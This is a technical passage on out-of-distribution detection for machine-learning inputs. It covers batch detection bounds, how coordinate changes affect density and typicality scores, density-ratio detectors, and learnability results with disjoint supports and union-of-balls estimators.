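1 − TV(Pⁿ, Qⁿ) = exp(−n I + o(n)), with I = −log inf_{0≤α≤1} ∫ p^α q^{1−α} dμ.

The number I is the Chernoff information, and o(n) is a term that becomes negligible relative to n as n grows. In the uniform example I = log 2, so each additional input halves the error. As long as P and Q differ at all, a detector can identify the source of a large enough batch with near certainty.

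The number of inputs needed depends on more than TV. Chakraborty and colleagues estimate it to be on the order of 1/TV², which is accurate for hard cases but too high for others. Two uniform distributions on intervals of length 1, shifted by 0.01, have a TV of 0.01, and 390 inputs bring the smallest possible error down to 1%. Two Gaussians with the same TV need about 34,000. The uniform distributions need fewer because a single input outside the shared interval shows for certain which distribution it came from, while any one draw from the Gaussians is only weak evidence.

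These gains require the inputs in a batch to come either all from P or all from Q. If each of ten inputs instead has only a 10% chance of coming from Q, the smallest error in telling the batch from ten draws from P is about 0.30 in the uniform example, rather than 0.0005. Even classifying the batch correctly does not identify which inputs came from Q. The calculation also assumes that the inputs are independent, but ten consecutive frames from a stationary camera may contain little more information than one.

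Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, build a detector from a probabilistic circuit, a generative model made of sums and products of simple distributions, for which many probabilities can be calculated exactly. Different parts of the circuit model different groups of variables. The detector averages the probabilities from many of these parts over a batch and flags the batch if the averages are too far from the values expected under the circuit.

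They tested it on five tabular datasets, treating one class as in-distribution and each of the other classes in turn as out-of-distribution. They set the threshold to give a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Batch size | Foreign batches caught | False alarms on real in-distribution batches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 71.6% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 98.7% | 8.6% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 17.8% |

With single inputs, the detector does practically no better than chance. Single inputs were more informative for handwritten digits reduced to 7 by 7 black-and-white pixels, and the share of out-of-distribution batches detected rose from 41.9% with one digit per batch to 99.7% with ten.

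The rise in false alarms comes from errors in the model. The circuit only approximates P, and a large batch makes the difference between P and the circuit detectable, just as it does the difference between P and Q. On batches that Bhumika K and colleagues drew from the circuit itself, the false-alarm rate stayed between 5.9% and 6.7% at every batch size. On real digits at the full 28 by 28 pixels, which are harder to model, the rate reached 82.3% for batches of 1,000. Larger batches therefore help only when the model's error is small compared with the difference between P and Q.

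A single image can also provide many values to test. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) use a continuous normalizing flow to turn an image back into noise, then test whether the noise's coordinates look like independent draws from a known distribution, as they would for an in-distribution image if the flow were perfect. They report that out-of-distribution images produce highly atypical noise, in ways that likelihood does not capture. The test can use information that a single density value discards, but it cannot lower the smallest possible error for one image, because the flow is invertible and the total variation distance between P and Q is therefore the same in the noise as in the pixels.

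## Can low density or atypicality define an outlier?

If all foreign data lie outside the support of P, the true density of P is enough to detect them. Foreign data inside the support have positive density, so detecting them requires a criterion other than zero density. Researchers have proposed low density, atypicality and a low ratio between two densities.

### How coordinates change the density

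Le Lan and Dinh require that an anomaly detector with unlimited data and a perfect density model give the same result for an image x as for f(x), where f is a continuous invertible map, such as a change of brightness scale. Their reason is that f changes how the scene is recorded but preserves all the information in the image. Classifiers can meet this requirement, because the best classifier for f(x) undoes f and then applies the best classifier for x.

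A density threshold does not meet it. By the same change-of-variables formula that gives a flow its density,

p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |det J_f(x)|,

the density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where f squeezes them together. A linear map changes every density by the same factor and preserves their order, but a non-linear map can reorder them.

Suppose the time x between two phone calls, in minutes, has density e^(−x). The table gives the density of a short wait and a long wait in three coordinate systems.

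| Coordinate | Density at a wait of 0.1 minutes | Density at a wait of 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.90 | 0.007 |
| y = e^(−x) | 1 | 1 |
| z = (1 − e^(−2x))/2 | 1.1 | 148 |

Long waits look like outliers in x. In y, every wait has the same density. *What makes an image realistic?* (Theis, 2024) also uses this change of coordinate. In z, longer waits have higher density, because all waits above five minutes fall in an interval only about 0.00002 long. The calls and their probabilities are the same in all three cases.

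A map to a uniform distribution exists in any number of dimensions if the density is positive on a convex set. The map replaces the first coordinate with its cumulative probability (the share of draws below it) and each later coordinate with its cumulative probability given the earlier ones. The result is uniform on the unit cube, so a density threshold there cannot distinguish between points.

Le Lan and Dinh's Proposition 1 allows any ranking at all. Let s be a continuous score that stays above some positive number. Keep the first D − 1 coordinates and replace the last with

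z_D = ∫₀^{x_D} p(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) / s(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) dt.

This stretches the space by a factor of p/s at each point, so the new density is p/(p/s) = s. The coordinate z in the table comes from this construction with s(x) = e^x.

One might try to remove this freedom by fixing the distribution in the new coordinates, as a normalizing flow does when it maps images to a standard Gaussian. Proposition 2 shows that this is not enough. In two or more dimensions, for any two interior points, there is a continuous invertible map that swaps their densities and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. The construction has three steps:

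1. Map the distribution to a uniform one, and stretch the space linearly so that a ball inside it contains both points at equal distances from its centre.
2. Rotate the ball by half a turn at that distance, with the angle shrinking smoothly to zero at the ball's surface. The two points change places, and the distribution stays uniform because a rotation preserves volume.
3. Undo the maps from the first step.

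An invertible map can swap the centre of a standard Gaussian with a point five standard deviations away and leave the distribution unchanged. Two flows can therefore both map CIFAR-10 to a perfect Gaussian but place different images near its centre. They would agree on the density in pixel space, but distance from the centre would not identify the outliers.

### The white pixels

Le Lan and Dinh also give an example in ordinary colour coordinates. They generate 15,625 pixels and arrange them in a square image. Each pixel has three colour values, drawn uniformly from one of three ranges.

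| Colour | Range of each value | Share of pixels | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-black | 0 to 10 | about 99.9% | about 0.001 |
| White | 255 to 256 | about 1 in 1,001 | about 0.001 |
| Dark grey | 10 to 11 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 |

(They print the white share as 1001⁻³, but the equal densities they report require 1/1001.)

The image should contain about 16 white pixels, which stand out against the black. Yet white has the same density as black, because black pixels are 1,000 times as common but are spread over a volume of 1,000 rather than 1. A density threshold can flag only the dark grey pixels, which the eye barely notices.

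There is some reason to flag the grey pixels, since they are the rarest. But density does not measure how far white is from every other colour. The support does not identify the white pixels as outliers either, because they belong to the distribution.

### Why points outside the support stay outside

Le Lan and Dinh assume that the density is positive at every input, because deep density models spread probability over the whole input space. Zhang and colleagues reply that no invertible transformation of the inputs can bring a point outside the support into it, so none can give such a point a higher density than in-distribution data.

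If x lies outside the support, some open region U around x has probability zero. A map f that is continuous in both directions turns U into an open region f(U) around f(x), which also has probability zero, so f(x) lies outside the new support. The same argument applied to the inverse map shows that points inside the support stay inside, so disjoint supports remain disjoint in all such coordinates.

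A map can, however, change the width of a gap. For example, it can shrink the gap between the intervals [0, 1] and [2, 3] to a millionth of its original width without closing it, and a detector with limited precision may then fail.

Most of this dispute is about the assumption of disjoint supports. Le Lan and Dinh accept that an input outside the support of the data distribution would be an anomaly, and their propositions do not cover that case.

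Their objection that Gaussian noise makes real supports overlap revives the argument only formally. In the earlier example of two pictures 1,109 noise standard deviations apart, a noisy copy of the foreign picture has a density about 10^267,000 times lower than a noisy copy of the in-distribution one. To reverse that order, a map would have to change relative volumes by the same factor, or about 10^87 for each of the 3,072 coordinates, which no plausible choice of file format or colour scale does.

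Their argument is stronger against fitted models, whose densities are positive everywhere and often much closer together. Stretching every coordinate by a factor of two around one kind of picture lowers its log-density by one bit per dimension, while the two Glow models in the previous section differed by only 0.22 bits per dimension on pictures from P. A fitted model's ranking can therefore depend on the coordinates, even though changing them doesn't alter which pictures belong to the true support.

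### The Gaussian shell and the typical set

Low density can also fail to identify an outlier in the original coordinates. For a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, where it is about 10^667 times that of an ordinary draw. But almost no draws fall near the centre, because the volume there is so small. Draws are on average about √3,072, or 55.4, from the centre, with a standard deviation of 0.7, and about 99.99% of them are at a distance between 52.6 and 58.3.

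Suppose Q is the same noise with its contrast reduced by 10%. Its draws lie at a distance of about 50 from the centre, so nearly all of them have higher density under P than P's own draws. A detector that flags low density therefore has an AUROC close to 0 when it tries to separate Q from P.

Flagging draws that leave the shell, in either direction, separates them almost perfectly. The typical set generalises the shell to other distributions. It contains the inputs for which

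| −log p(x) − H | ≤ ε,

where H is the entropy, the average of −log p(x) over draws from P, and ε is a tolerance. For a batch of M inputs, the average of −log p(x) over the batch replaces the single value.

The typical set hypothesis holds that relevant out-of-distribution data can have high density under the true distribution P and still lie outside its typical set. This would explain why models can assign high density to images of house numbers but never generate them.

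Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned the idea into a test for batches:

1. Estimate H by averaging −log p_θ(x) over the training images.
2. Draw many batches of size M from held-out in-distribution images and record how far each batch's average is from H.
3. Set ε to the 99th percentile of these distances, and flag any new batch that exceeds it.

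With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number pictures and all batches of ten, with about 1% false alarms. It flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 pictures per batch. For a Glow model trained on celebrity faces, the average for CIFAR-10 pictures was closer to H than the average for new faces was. No threshold on distance from H can flag the CIFAR-10 pictures without also flagging the faces.

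### Objections to typicality

Zhang and colleagues object that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. In 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable sequence is all heads, with probability 3 × 10⁻¹³, but it is not typical, because typical sequences have about 75 heads. Each sequence with exactly 75 heads has probability 4 × 10⁻²⁵. Replacing one of these sequences in the typical set with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with slightly more probability. The typical set therefore cannot be justified over other sets by being small and holding nearly all the probability.

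The argument is sound, but most people would still suspect a coin that landed heads 100 times, because they can think of an alternative explanation, such as a coin with two heads, that makes this sequence certain. No comparably simple explanation favours one particular mixed sequence of 75 heads and 25 tails. The suspicion comes from comparing two hypotheses, so typicality under the fair-coin hypothesis alone can't account for it.

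Theis shows that this omission lets the test accept inputs that don't look like draws from P. If the coin is fair, every sequence of 100 tosses has the same probability, so every sequence is typical, including all heads. In the Gaussian case, the test checks only the distance from the centre. A photograph of a house number passes if someone rescales its pixel values to put it 55.4 from the centre, although it looks nothing like noise. Theis concludes that typicality is necessary but not sufficient for an input to look like a draw from P.

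Typicality also depends on the coordinates, because it uses the density. After the map to a uniform distribution, every point is typical.

Zhang and colleagues mainly object that the hypothesis requires the supports of CIFAR-10 and SVHN to overlap. They attribute the success of typicality tests to estimation error. If a fitted model wrongly assigns very high density to images of house numbers, a test that flags unusually high densities will detect them, whatever their true density. Good results with the test therefore don't show whether the hypothesis or estimation error is the right explanation.

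The typical set of a fitted model can also be too large. *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions* (2020) compares learned densities with a known true distribution. Almost all samples from the true distribution were typical under each learned density, but only about 40% of samples from the learned densities were typical under the true distribution.

### The case for typicality on single images

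Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, defend the reasoning behind the typicality test but accept that the test has limits. For a Gaussian, −log p(x) is close to its average, but this isn't guaranteed for general distributions. They propose looking for structure that a good model should have removed.

Their white noise test predicts each pixel value from the preceding ones and subtracts the prediction, leaving a residual. If the model is perfect, the residuals of in-distribution images are uncorrelated. The test adds up the squared correlations between residuals at chosen distances within the image and flags images with a large total. It can detect a repeating sequence even if it lies exactly on the Gaussian shell.

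Wang and colleagues used autoregressive models to compare the tests on single images. They measured atypicality by how far the log-density was from its in-distribution median. The ratio score in the table compares the model with an image compressor, as explained below. All values are AUROCs.

| In-distribution | Foreign | Low density | Atypicality | Ratio | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
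| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.15 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.85 |

Atypicality detects outliers better than chance on every pair of datasets, unlike low density. But it does worse than low density at detecting faces with a model trained on CIFAR-10. The faces already tend to have lower density than CIFAR-10 images, and the atypicality test is two-sided, so it also flags CIFAR-10 images with unusually high density.

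Wang and colleagues take the white noise test's success as a sign that likelihood's failure to detect outliers does not prove the models wrong. But the test is weak evidence about the densities, because it uses only the average prediction for each pixel. A model can predict these averages well and still assign far too much density to out-of-distribution images.

The white noise test can also succeed without information about what a picture shows. Using a simple linear model, it detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.95 when CIFAR-10 was in-distribution, so correlations between pixels are enough to separate these two datasets. When Wang and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 against the CIFAR-100 classes that do not resemble it, the white noise test with an autoregressive model reached only 0.58, and atypicality reached 0.57.

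### Density ratios

A ratio score makes the alternative hypothesis explicit. It divides the density p of P by q̃, a guess at the density of the foreign data, and flags inputs where p(x)/q̃(x) is low. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor |det J_f(x)|, so the ratio stays the same.

*Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this for particle physics, where researchers search collision data for signs of unknown particles. In the paper's simplest example, P and Q are Gaussians with standard deviation 1, with P centred at 0 and Q at 1. The AUROCs for this pair are as follows.

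| Coordinate | Density of P as the score | Ratio of the true densities |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Cumulative probability of x under P | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| tanh(x + 2) | 0.25 | 0.76 |

Kasieczka and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained detectors on a two-dimensional version. A normalizing flow and an autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs its input) worked reasonably well in the original coordinates and failed in the second set. In the third, they ranked foreign data as less anomalous than normal data. A classifier that estimated the ratio performed equally well in all three.

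Bishop's density threshold also assumes that foreign data are spread evenly over the space, but what counts as "evenly" depends on the coordinate system. In the phone example, waits spread evenly over the coordinate z have density 2e^(−2x) in x, the density of waits when calls arrive twice as often. The reversed ranking is the best possible one for detecting those foreign calls, because longer waits are stronger evidence for P. Choosing coordinates for a density threshold therefore implicitly chooses q̃.

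Zhang and Wischik show that many existing detectors are ratio scores with different guesses:

- A second generative model learns from in-distribution pictures that have been altered to destroy their subject but keep their background. If subject and background are independent, the background's contribution cancels in the ratio.
- A second model learns from a large, general collection of images.
- A model that sees only a small neighbourhood of each pixel serves as q̃, so that the ratio keeps the larger structures in the picture.
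- An image compressor that needs L(x) bits for a picture defines q̃(x) as proportional to 2^(−L(x)), which gives the score log₂ p(x) + L(x).

Suppose a photograph of a frog takes 10,500 bits to encode with the model and 14,000 with the compressor, while a smooth image of a house number takes 7,000 and 8,000. Fewer bits under the model mean a higher probability, so the house number scores higher on likelihood alone. Subtracting the model's bits from the compressor's gives ratio scores of 3,500 for the frog and 1,000 for the house number, so the frog scores higher on the ratio.

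The correction relies on foreign images being easier to compress. In the table above, the compressor ratio scored 0.39, worse than chance, with TinyImageNet as in-distribution and CIFAR-10 as foreign. Wang and colleagues also built a pair from generated images in which the foreign ones were slightly harder to compress, and the ratio with an autoregressive model failed completely on that pair.

No score avoids this dependence on the foreign data. Zhang and colleagues prove that for practically any score computed from one input, some Q different from P produces the same distribution of scores. In one of their examples, P is a two-dimensional Gaussian, and moving each draw from P onto a diagonal line, without changing its distance from the centre, gives Q. Density and typicality both have an AUROC of 0.5 on this pair, although a detector that flags points on the line would be perfect. Because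 of the same limit, Amram, Letizia and Kuusela (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning*, advise physicists to build in assumptions about plausible signals and to combine methods that rest on different assumptions.

Theis's answer is to guess everything at once. His "universal critic" replaces q̃ with a weighted mixture of every distribution that a computer program can describe, giving simpler ones more weight. Up to a constant, its score is

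U(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x),

where P(x) is the probability of x and K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. High values mark foreign inputs. For 100 tosses of a fair coin, −log₂ P(x) is always 100. A short program can print 100 heads, so U is large, but a random-looking sequence needs about 100 bits and U is near zero. No algorithm can compute K exactly, and a file compressor gives only a rough upper bound. The mixture also pays a penalty for every foreign distribution that takes many bits to describe, so it may miss complicated ones.

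A detector can sometimes learn the ratio from data instead of guessing. Suppose that an unlabelled stream contains a share λ of foreign inputs. A classifier trained to separate this stream from known in-distribution data learns a function of

[(1 − λ)p(x) + λq(x)] / p(x) = (1 − λ) + λ q(x)/p(x),

which ranks inputs exactly as the true ratio does. Amram and colleagues prefer this approach to outlier detection when a suitable mixed sample exists. It requires enough foreign inputs to have already arrived, and the in-distribution part of the stream must match the reference data. Otherwise the classifier learns that mismatch.

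If P and Q have disjoint supports and p is the true density, the guess q̃ hardly matters. As long as q̃ is positive, the ratio p/q̃ is zero at inputs from Q and above zero at inputs from P. But a fitted density is usually positive at inputs from Q too, so the choice of q̃ can still determine whether the detector works.

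## Are disjoint supports enough to learn a detector?

When P and Q have disjoint supports, anyone who knows the support of P can detect every input from Q by checking whether it lies outside that support. In practice, the support is unknown, and a detector has to be learned from a finite sample of P. Disjoint supports alone are not enough for that, but a gap of known width between the supports is.

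### Every score has a blind spot

Even exact knowledge of P does not protect a detector against every Q. As the previous section mentioned, practically any score φ(x) has some Q that it cannot tell from P. Zhang and colleagues, who prove this as their Proposition 1, construct such a Q as follows:

1. Group together all the inputs that have the same score.
2. Within each group, move some probability from one part to another, leaving the group's total unchanged.
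3. Take the result as Q. Every score is as probable under Q as under P, so any threshold flags the same share of draws from both, and the AUROC is 0.5.

One of their examples folds a two-dimensional standard Gaussian P into a distribution Q by flipping the sign of x₂ whenever x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs. All the folded points lie in the upper right and lower left quarters of the plane, at the same distances from the centre as before. The density of P depends only on that distance, so a density threshold does no better than chance at telling Q from P. Someone who knew about the fold could flag every point in those two quarters, which would catch every draw from Q and wrongly flag half the draws from P, for an AUROC of 0.75.

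*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves a version with two foreign distributions that have the same scores as P. The construction fails only if almost every input has a unique score, which is rare when a score reduces thousands of pixel values to one number.

The proposition does not settle the case of disjoint supports, because the Q in its proof has the same support as P. If Q must lie outside that support, the only difficulty is finding the support from samples.

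### What it means to learn a detector

Learning theory asks whether one algorithm succeeds for every pair (P, Q) in some set of allowed pairs. The algorithm receives n independent draws from P, and none from Q, and returns a rule h that accepts or flags each input. If a share α of later inputs comes from Q, the risk of the rule is its overall error rate,

R(h) = (1 − α) · P(h flags x) + α · Q(h accepts x).

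The algorithm chooses h from a hypothesis class H, such as all the rules that a particular neural network can express. Fang and colleagues call OOD detection learnable if, for every allowed pair, the expected risk exceeds the lowest risk in H by at most ε(n). The bound ε(n) must shrink to zero as n grows and be the same for all pairs. They also assume that α is unknown.

Their first theorem shows that if all pairs are allowed, including overlapping ones, detection is not learnable for any class with at least two different rules. In the earlier example of uniform distributions on [0, 1] and [0.5, 1.5], the best rule flags everything above 1 if α is 1%, and everything above 0.5 if α is 99%. Using the first rule in the second case would raise the risk from 0.005 to 0.495. The training sample comes from P alone and contains no information about α, so no algorithm can return the best rule in both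 cases.

Part of this failure comes from not knowing α. Konstantin Garov and Kamalika Chaudhuri point out in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that if α is known, detection can be learnable for some sets that include overlapping pairs.

### Disjoint supports with a limited hypothesis class

The next theorem by Fang and colleagues allows only pairs with disjoint supports and also limits the hypothesis class. The limit uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that the rules in a class can divide into accepted and flagged in every possible way. For example, the rules "accept everything up to t" on a line can accept or flag any single point. Their VC dimension is 1 because, given two points, no rule accepts the right one and flags the left one.

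A finite VC dimension guarantees learnability in ordinary supervised learning, where the training data include examples of both classes. Fang and colleagues prove that it does not guarantee learnability in OOD detection with disjoint supports. Their theorem covers any class of finite VC dimension in which every possible input is flagged by at least one rule and there is no limit to how many inputs a rule can accept. Neural networks of a fixed size normally have a finite VC dimension.

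Threshold rules, which accept everything up to some t, can fail to separate P from Q even when their supports are disjoint. For example, no threshold works if P produces 0 and 2 with equal probability and Q always produces 1. The best threshold rule then accepts everything if foreign inputs are rare, and flags everything above 0.5 if they are common. It therefore depends on α, as it does when the distributions overlap.

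Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for the AUROC. Suppose a family of scores can rank any chosen input lowest, and its pairwise comparisons have VC dimension d. Then detection with disjoint supports is not learnable if there are at least (28d + 14) log(14d + 7) possible inputs. Even when d is one billion, this threshold is below 10¹², while there are about 10^7,398 possible images of CIFAR-10's size.

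### Finite input spaces and finite lists of training distributions

Disjoint supports can be enough if the number of possible inputs is finite. For this case, Fang and colleagues assume that the class of candidate detection rules includes one that accepts every input and, for each input, at least one that flags it. They show that detection is then learnable if and only if the class contains practically every possible rule.

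A simple algorithm for this case memorises the training sample and accepts only inputs that appear in it. Because the supports are disjoint, it never accepts a foreign input. Its expected false-alarm rate is the probability that a new draw from P is missing from the sample, which is at most K/(e·n) for K possible inputs and a sample of size n, where e is about 2.718. For pictures of CIFAR-10's size, this bound becomes useful only after about 10^7,398 training pictures. So although storing pixels as whole numbers makes detection formally learnable, with a realistic sample this algorithm would flag nearly every new photograph of a frog or a truck.

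Fang and colleagues prove another positive result by assuming that P comes from a finite list of candidates, since developers work with a short list of datasets. Their compatibility condition requires that, for each candidate P and every ε > 0, the class contain a single rule whose false-alarm rate and miss rate are both within ε of the best in the class, whichever allowed Q accompanies that P. If the input space is bounded, detection is learnable exactly when this condition holds, and the excess risk can shrink almost as fast as 1/√n.

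If the supports are disjoint and the class is unrestricted, the condition always holds, because the rule that accepts exactly the support of P makes no errors against any allowed Q. The algorithm only has to identify which distribution on the list produced the sample and return a rule prepared for it. But preparing those rules requires knowing the support of every distribution on the list, and finding the support was the original problem.

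### Holes that no sample reveals

Garov and Chaudhuri removed the limit on the hypothesis class and relaxed the definition of learnability. Uniform learnability requires that a number of samples N(ε, δ), fixed in advance, bring the risk within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ for every allowed pair. Non-uniform learnability lets the algorithm keep drawing samples until it meets its own stopping condition, so it can use more samples for a complicated P than for a simple one.

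Disjoint supports are not enough even for non-uniform learnability. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that for every algorithm, some pair with disjoint supports gives an expected risk of at least α(1 − α). The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Let P be uniform on [0, 1]. For some number M, the algorithm almost always stops within M draws.
2. Pick a point y in [0, 1]. Cut an interval of tiny width w around y out of P and move its probability to the point 3. Call the new distribution P_y, and let Q_y always produce y. Their supports are disjoint.
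3. M draws all miss the interval with probability at least 1 − Mw. If w is small enough, the algorithm almost always receives the same sample, and so returns the same rule, whether the source is P or P_y.
4. If this rule accepts y with probability a(y), its risk on the pair (P_y, Q_y) is at least about α·a(y). To keep the risk at or below some λ for every pair, a(y) can be at most λ/α for every y.
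5. The rule therefore accepts at most a share λ/α of [0, 1] on average. When the source is P itself, its risk is at least (1 − α)(1 − λ/α), and this is at most λ only if λ ≥ α(1 − α).

This floor is 0.25 when half of the inputs are foreign and 0.09 when a tenth are. The true floor is higher, because step 4 counts only the misses on each pair and leaves out the false alarms. If V is the average share of [0, 1] that the rule accepts, the total risk averaged over all y is about

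(1 − α)(1 − V) + αV,

which is never below the smaller of α and 1 − α. One can reach that risk without any data, by accepting every input or flagging every input. In the worst case, then, no algorithm can guarantee anything better than ignoring the inputs altogether.

The construction also disproves Fang and colleagues' conjecture that a finite VC dimension is enough for learning if the class contains a nearly perfect rule for each pair. Rules of the form "accept everything except one point" separate all the pairs above, and their VC dimension is 1. Garov and Chaudhuri note that the construction also works with distributions that have ordinary densities.

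The result describes a worst case, in which Q sits inside a hole in P that is too small to detect from the sample. Images of house numbers, for example, are not chosen to fit into gaps between the images in CIFAR-10. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that averaging over plausible pairs of P and Q might give more positive results, but this would require defining which pairs are plausible.

### Assumptions that make detection learnable

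An algorithm can estimate its false-alarm rate by testing its rule on fresh draws from P, but it has no draws from Q for estimating its miss rate. Each of Garov and Chaudhuri's positive results therefore relies on an assumption that keeps misses rare. For the results in the table, the algorithm knows the constants in each assumption, such as the width of the gap.

| Assumption besides disjoint supports | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
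|---|---|---|
| None | no | no |
| A gap wider than τ | yes | if the support of P has a known maximum diameter |
| Hölder-continuous density for P or for Q | yes | if the support of P has a known maximum diameter |
| Convex support for P, in two or more dimensions | no | no |
| Convex support for P, and P has a density | yes | no, even with a known maximum diameter |

A density f is Hölder continuous if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C|x − y|^γ for fixed constants C and γ > 0, so it cannot jump. If Q has such a density, the density is zero on the support of P and small close to it. Small regions around the training inputs then have little probability under Q, so the algorithm can safely accept them. If P has such a density instead, it must fall to zero before it reaches the support of Q. The algorithm can divide the space into small cubes and accept only those that contain enough training inputs.

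A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. If the support of P is convex, it contains the convex hull of the training inputs, the smallest convex set that includes them all, so the algorithm can accept every point in the hull. But the hull can miss most of P, even in the plane. Suppose that P spreads 99% of its probability around the edge of a disc and puts 1% inside. The hull of any finite sample is a polygon that touches the edge only at its corners, so it contains at most 1% of the probability. Requiring P to have a density rules out this example, but for any sample size fixed in advance, a density concentrated on a thin enough ring causes nearly the same failure.

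Convexity is also implausible for photographs. Averaging a picture of a frog with a picture of a truck gives a double exposure, which CIFAR-10 is unlikely to contain.

### The union-of-balls detector

If there is a gap wider than τ, a simple detector can accept only inputs within distance τ of a training input. The accepted region is a union of balls of radius τ. No ball contains a foreign input, so the detector never misses one, and its only errors are false alarms on parts of P that the balls do not yet cover.

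Garov and Chaudhuri bound the number of samples needed by dividing the space into cubes:

1. Enclose the support of P in a ball of radius R and divide it into cubes with sides of τ/√D. Any two points in one cube are then at most τ apart. This takes fewer than M = (2√D·R/τ)^D cubes.
2. If a cube contains a training input, the detector accepts the whole cube.
3. Ignore the cubes with probability below ε/M, since together they hold less than ε.
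4. N draws all miss any one of the other cubes with probability at most exp(−εN/M). The chance of missing at least one of them is at most M times as large, so it is below δ if

N ≥ (M/ε) ln(M/δ).

With R = 1, τ = 0.1 and ε = δ = 0.05, M is 20 on a line and about 2,400 draws are enough. In the plane, M is 800 and the bound rises to about 155,000 draws.

Without a limit on R, no fixed number of draws is enough. Suppose P is spread evenly over 2N points and Q over N others, all more than τ apart. After N draws, at least half of P's points are missing from the sample, which gives no way to tell them from Q's points. A non-uniform algorithm can handle this case by sampling until almost no new draws fall outside the balls.

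The same region is a standard estimate of a support in statistics. Devroye and Wise (1980), in *Detection of Abnormal Behavior Via Nonparametric Estimation of the Support*, introduced it more than four decades earlier. Aaron, Cholaquidis and Cuevas (2017), in *Detection of low dimensionality and data denoising via set estimation techniques*, write it as

Ŝ_n(r) = B(X₁, r) ∪ … ∪ B(X_n, r),

where B(X_i, r) is the ball of radius r around the training input X_i. In the usual version, the radius shrinks towards zero as n grows, so nobody has to know the width of a gap. *Estimation of surface area* (2020) describes this estimator as universally consistent, meaning that it approaches the true support whatever P is.

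This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because disjoint supports guarantee success in the limit but no error rate at any particular sample size. For any fixed pair with disjoint supports, the risk of the Devroye–Wise detector goes to zero if the radius shrinks slowly enough, because the balls eventually cover nearly all of P and the share of Q within the radius of P's support vanishes. But we cannot tell from the sample whether it is large enough. At any sample size, P may still have a hole smaller than the current radius, with Q inside it. A known gap between the supports makes it possible to guarantee an error rate at a given sample size.

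Nearest-neighbour detectors use the same rule with a tuned threshold, usually on a network's features instead of pixels. Fang and colleagues state that a detector of this kind is consistent if there is a gap, the input space is closed and bounded, and the known classes are themselves learnable. But when the detector uses features, the gap has to exist in feature space, and a network can map two different pictures to the same features.

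### What the manifold hypothesis adds

Of the assumptions in the table, only the gap fits data on manifolds well. A distribution on a lower-dimensional manifold has no density in pixel space, so it cannot meet the Hölder condition, and a curved manifold is not convex.

Adding noise gives the images densities, but neither uniform nor Gaussian noise both meets the Hölder condition and keeps the supports disjoint. Uniform dequantization makes the density jump to zero at the edge of the support, which violates the condition. Gaussian noise makes the density smooth, but the supports then overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri use the Gaussian as an example of a density that meets the condition, but no Q can have a support disjoint from a Gaussian's.

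The gap condition, by contrast, concerns only distances, so it applies to sets of any dimension. The union-of-balls detector also needs a smaller sample when the manifold has low dimension, even without any information about the manifold. Cubes that the manifold does not pass through have zero probability under P, so the sample needs no points in them.

Covering numbers illustrate the saving. It takes roughly L^d balls to cover a d-dimensional set that is L times as wide as each ball, ignoring factors that depend on the dimension and on how the set curves. With L = 4, the counts are as follows.

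| Dimension of the set | Balls needed, roughly |
|---|---|
| 8 | 4⁸, or about 66,000 |
| 25 (close to the estimates for CIFAR-10) | 4²⁵, or about 10¹⁵ |
| 3,072 (all of pixel space) | 4^3,072, or about 10^1,850 |

These figures are illustrative, not measurements of CIFAR-10. Low dimension reduces the count by more than 1,800 orders of magnitude, but 10¹⁵ is still about 20 billion times the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10's training set. A sample of 50,000 images would match the count only in about eight dimensions. In 25 dimensions, it would match only if the set were at most about 1.5 times as wide as a ball, which would require a very wide gap.

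The convergence rate of the Devroye–Wise estimator leads to the same conclusion. For supports with sufficiently smooth boundaries, *Rate of convergence for geometric inference based on the empirical Christoffel function* (2019) gives an error of order (log n / n)^(1/p), where n is the number of samples and p is the dimension. The error is the Hausdorff distance between the estimated and true supports, which is the greatest distance from any point in either set to the other set. For 50,000 samples, ignoring constants, the formula gives 0.015 in 2 dimensions, 0.71 in 25 and 0.997 in 3,072.

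The manifold hypothesis thus makes the guarantee much less impractical, but does not explain why detectors work with ordinary datasets. The counts assume that P is spread over the whole set. If most of P's probability lies in a few small clusters, far fewer balls are enough to keep false alarms rare.

A small amount of noise gives the data full dimension, but it need not make the detector fail. Two copies of one CIFAR-sized picture with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ are typically about 78σ apart. If σ is one grey level, a radius of 100 levels covers this distance, while pictures of different scenes may be more than 1,000 levels apart. The gap between the supports has to be wider than the radius, and therefore much wider than the noise in any one pixel.

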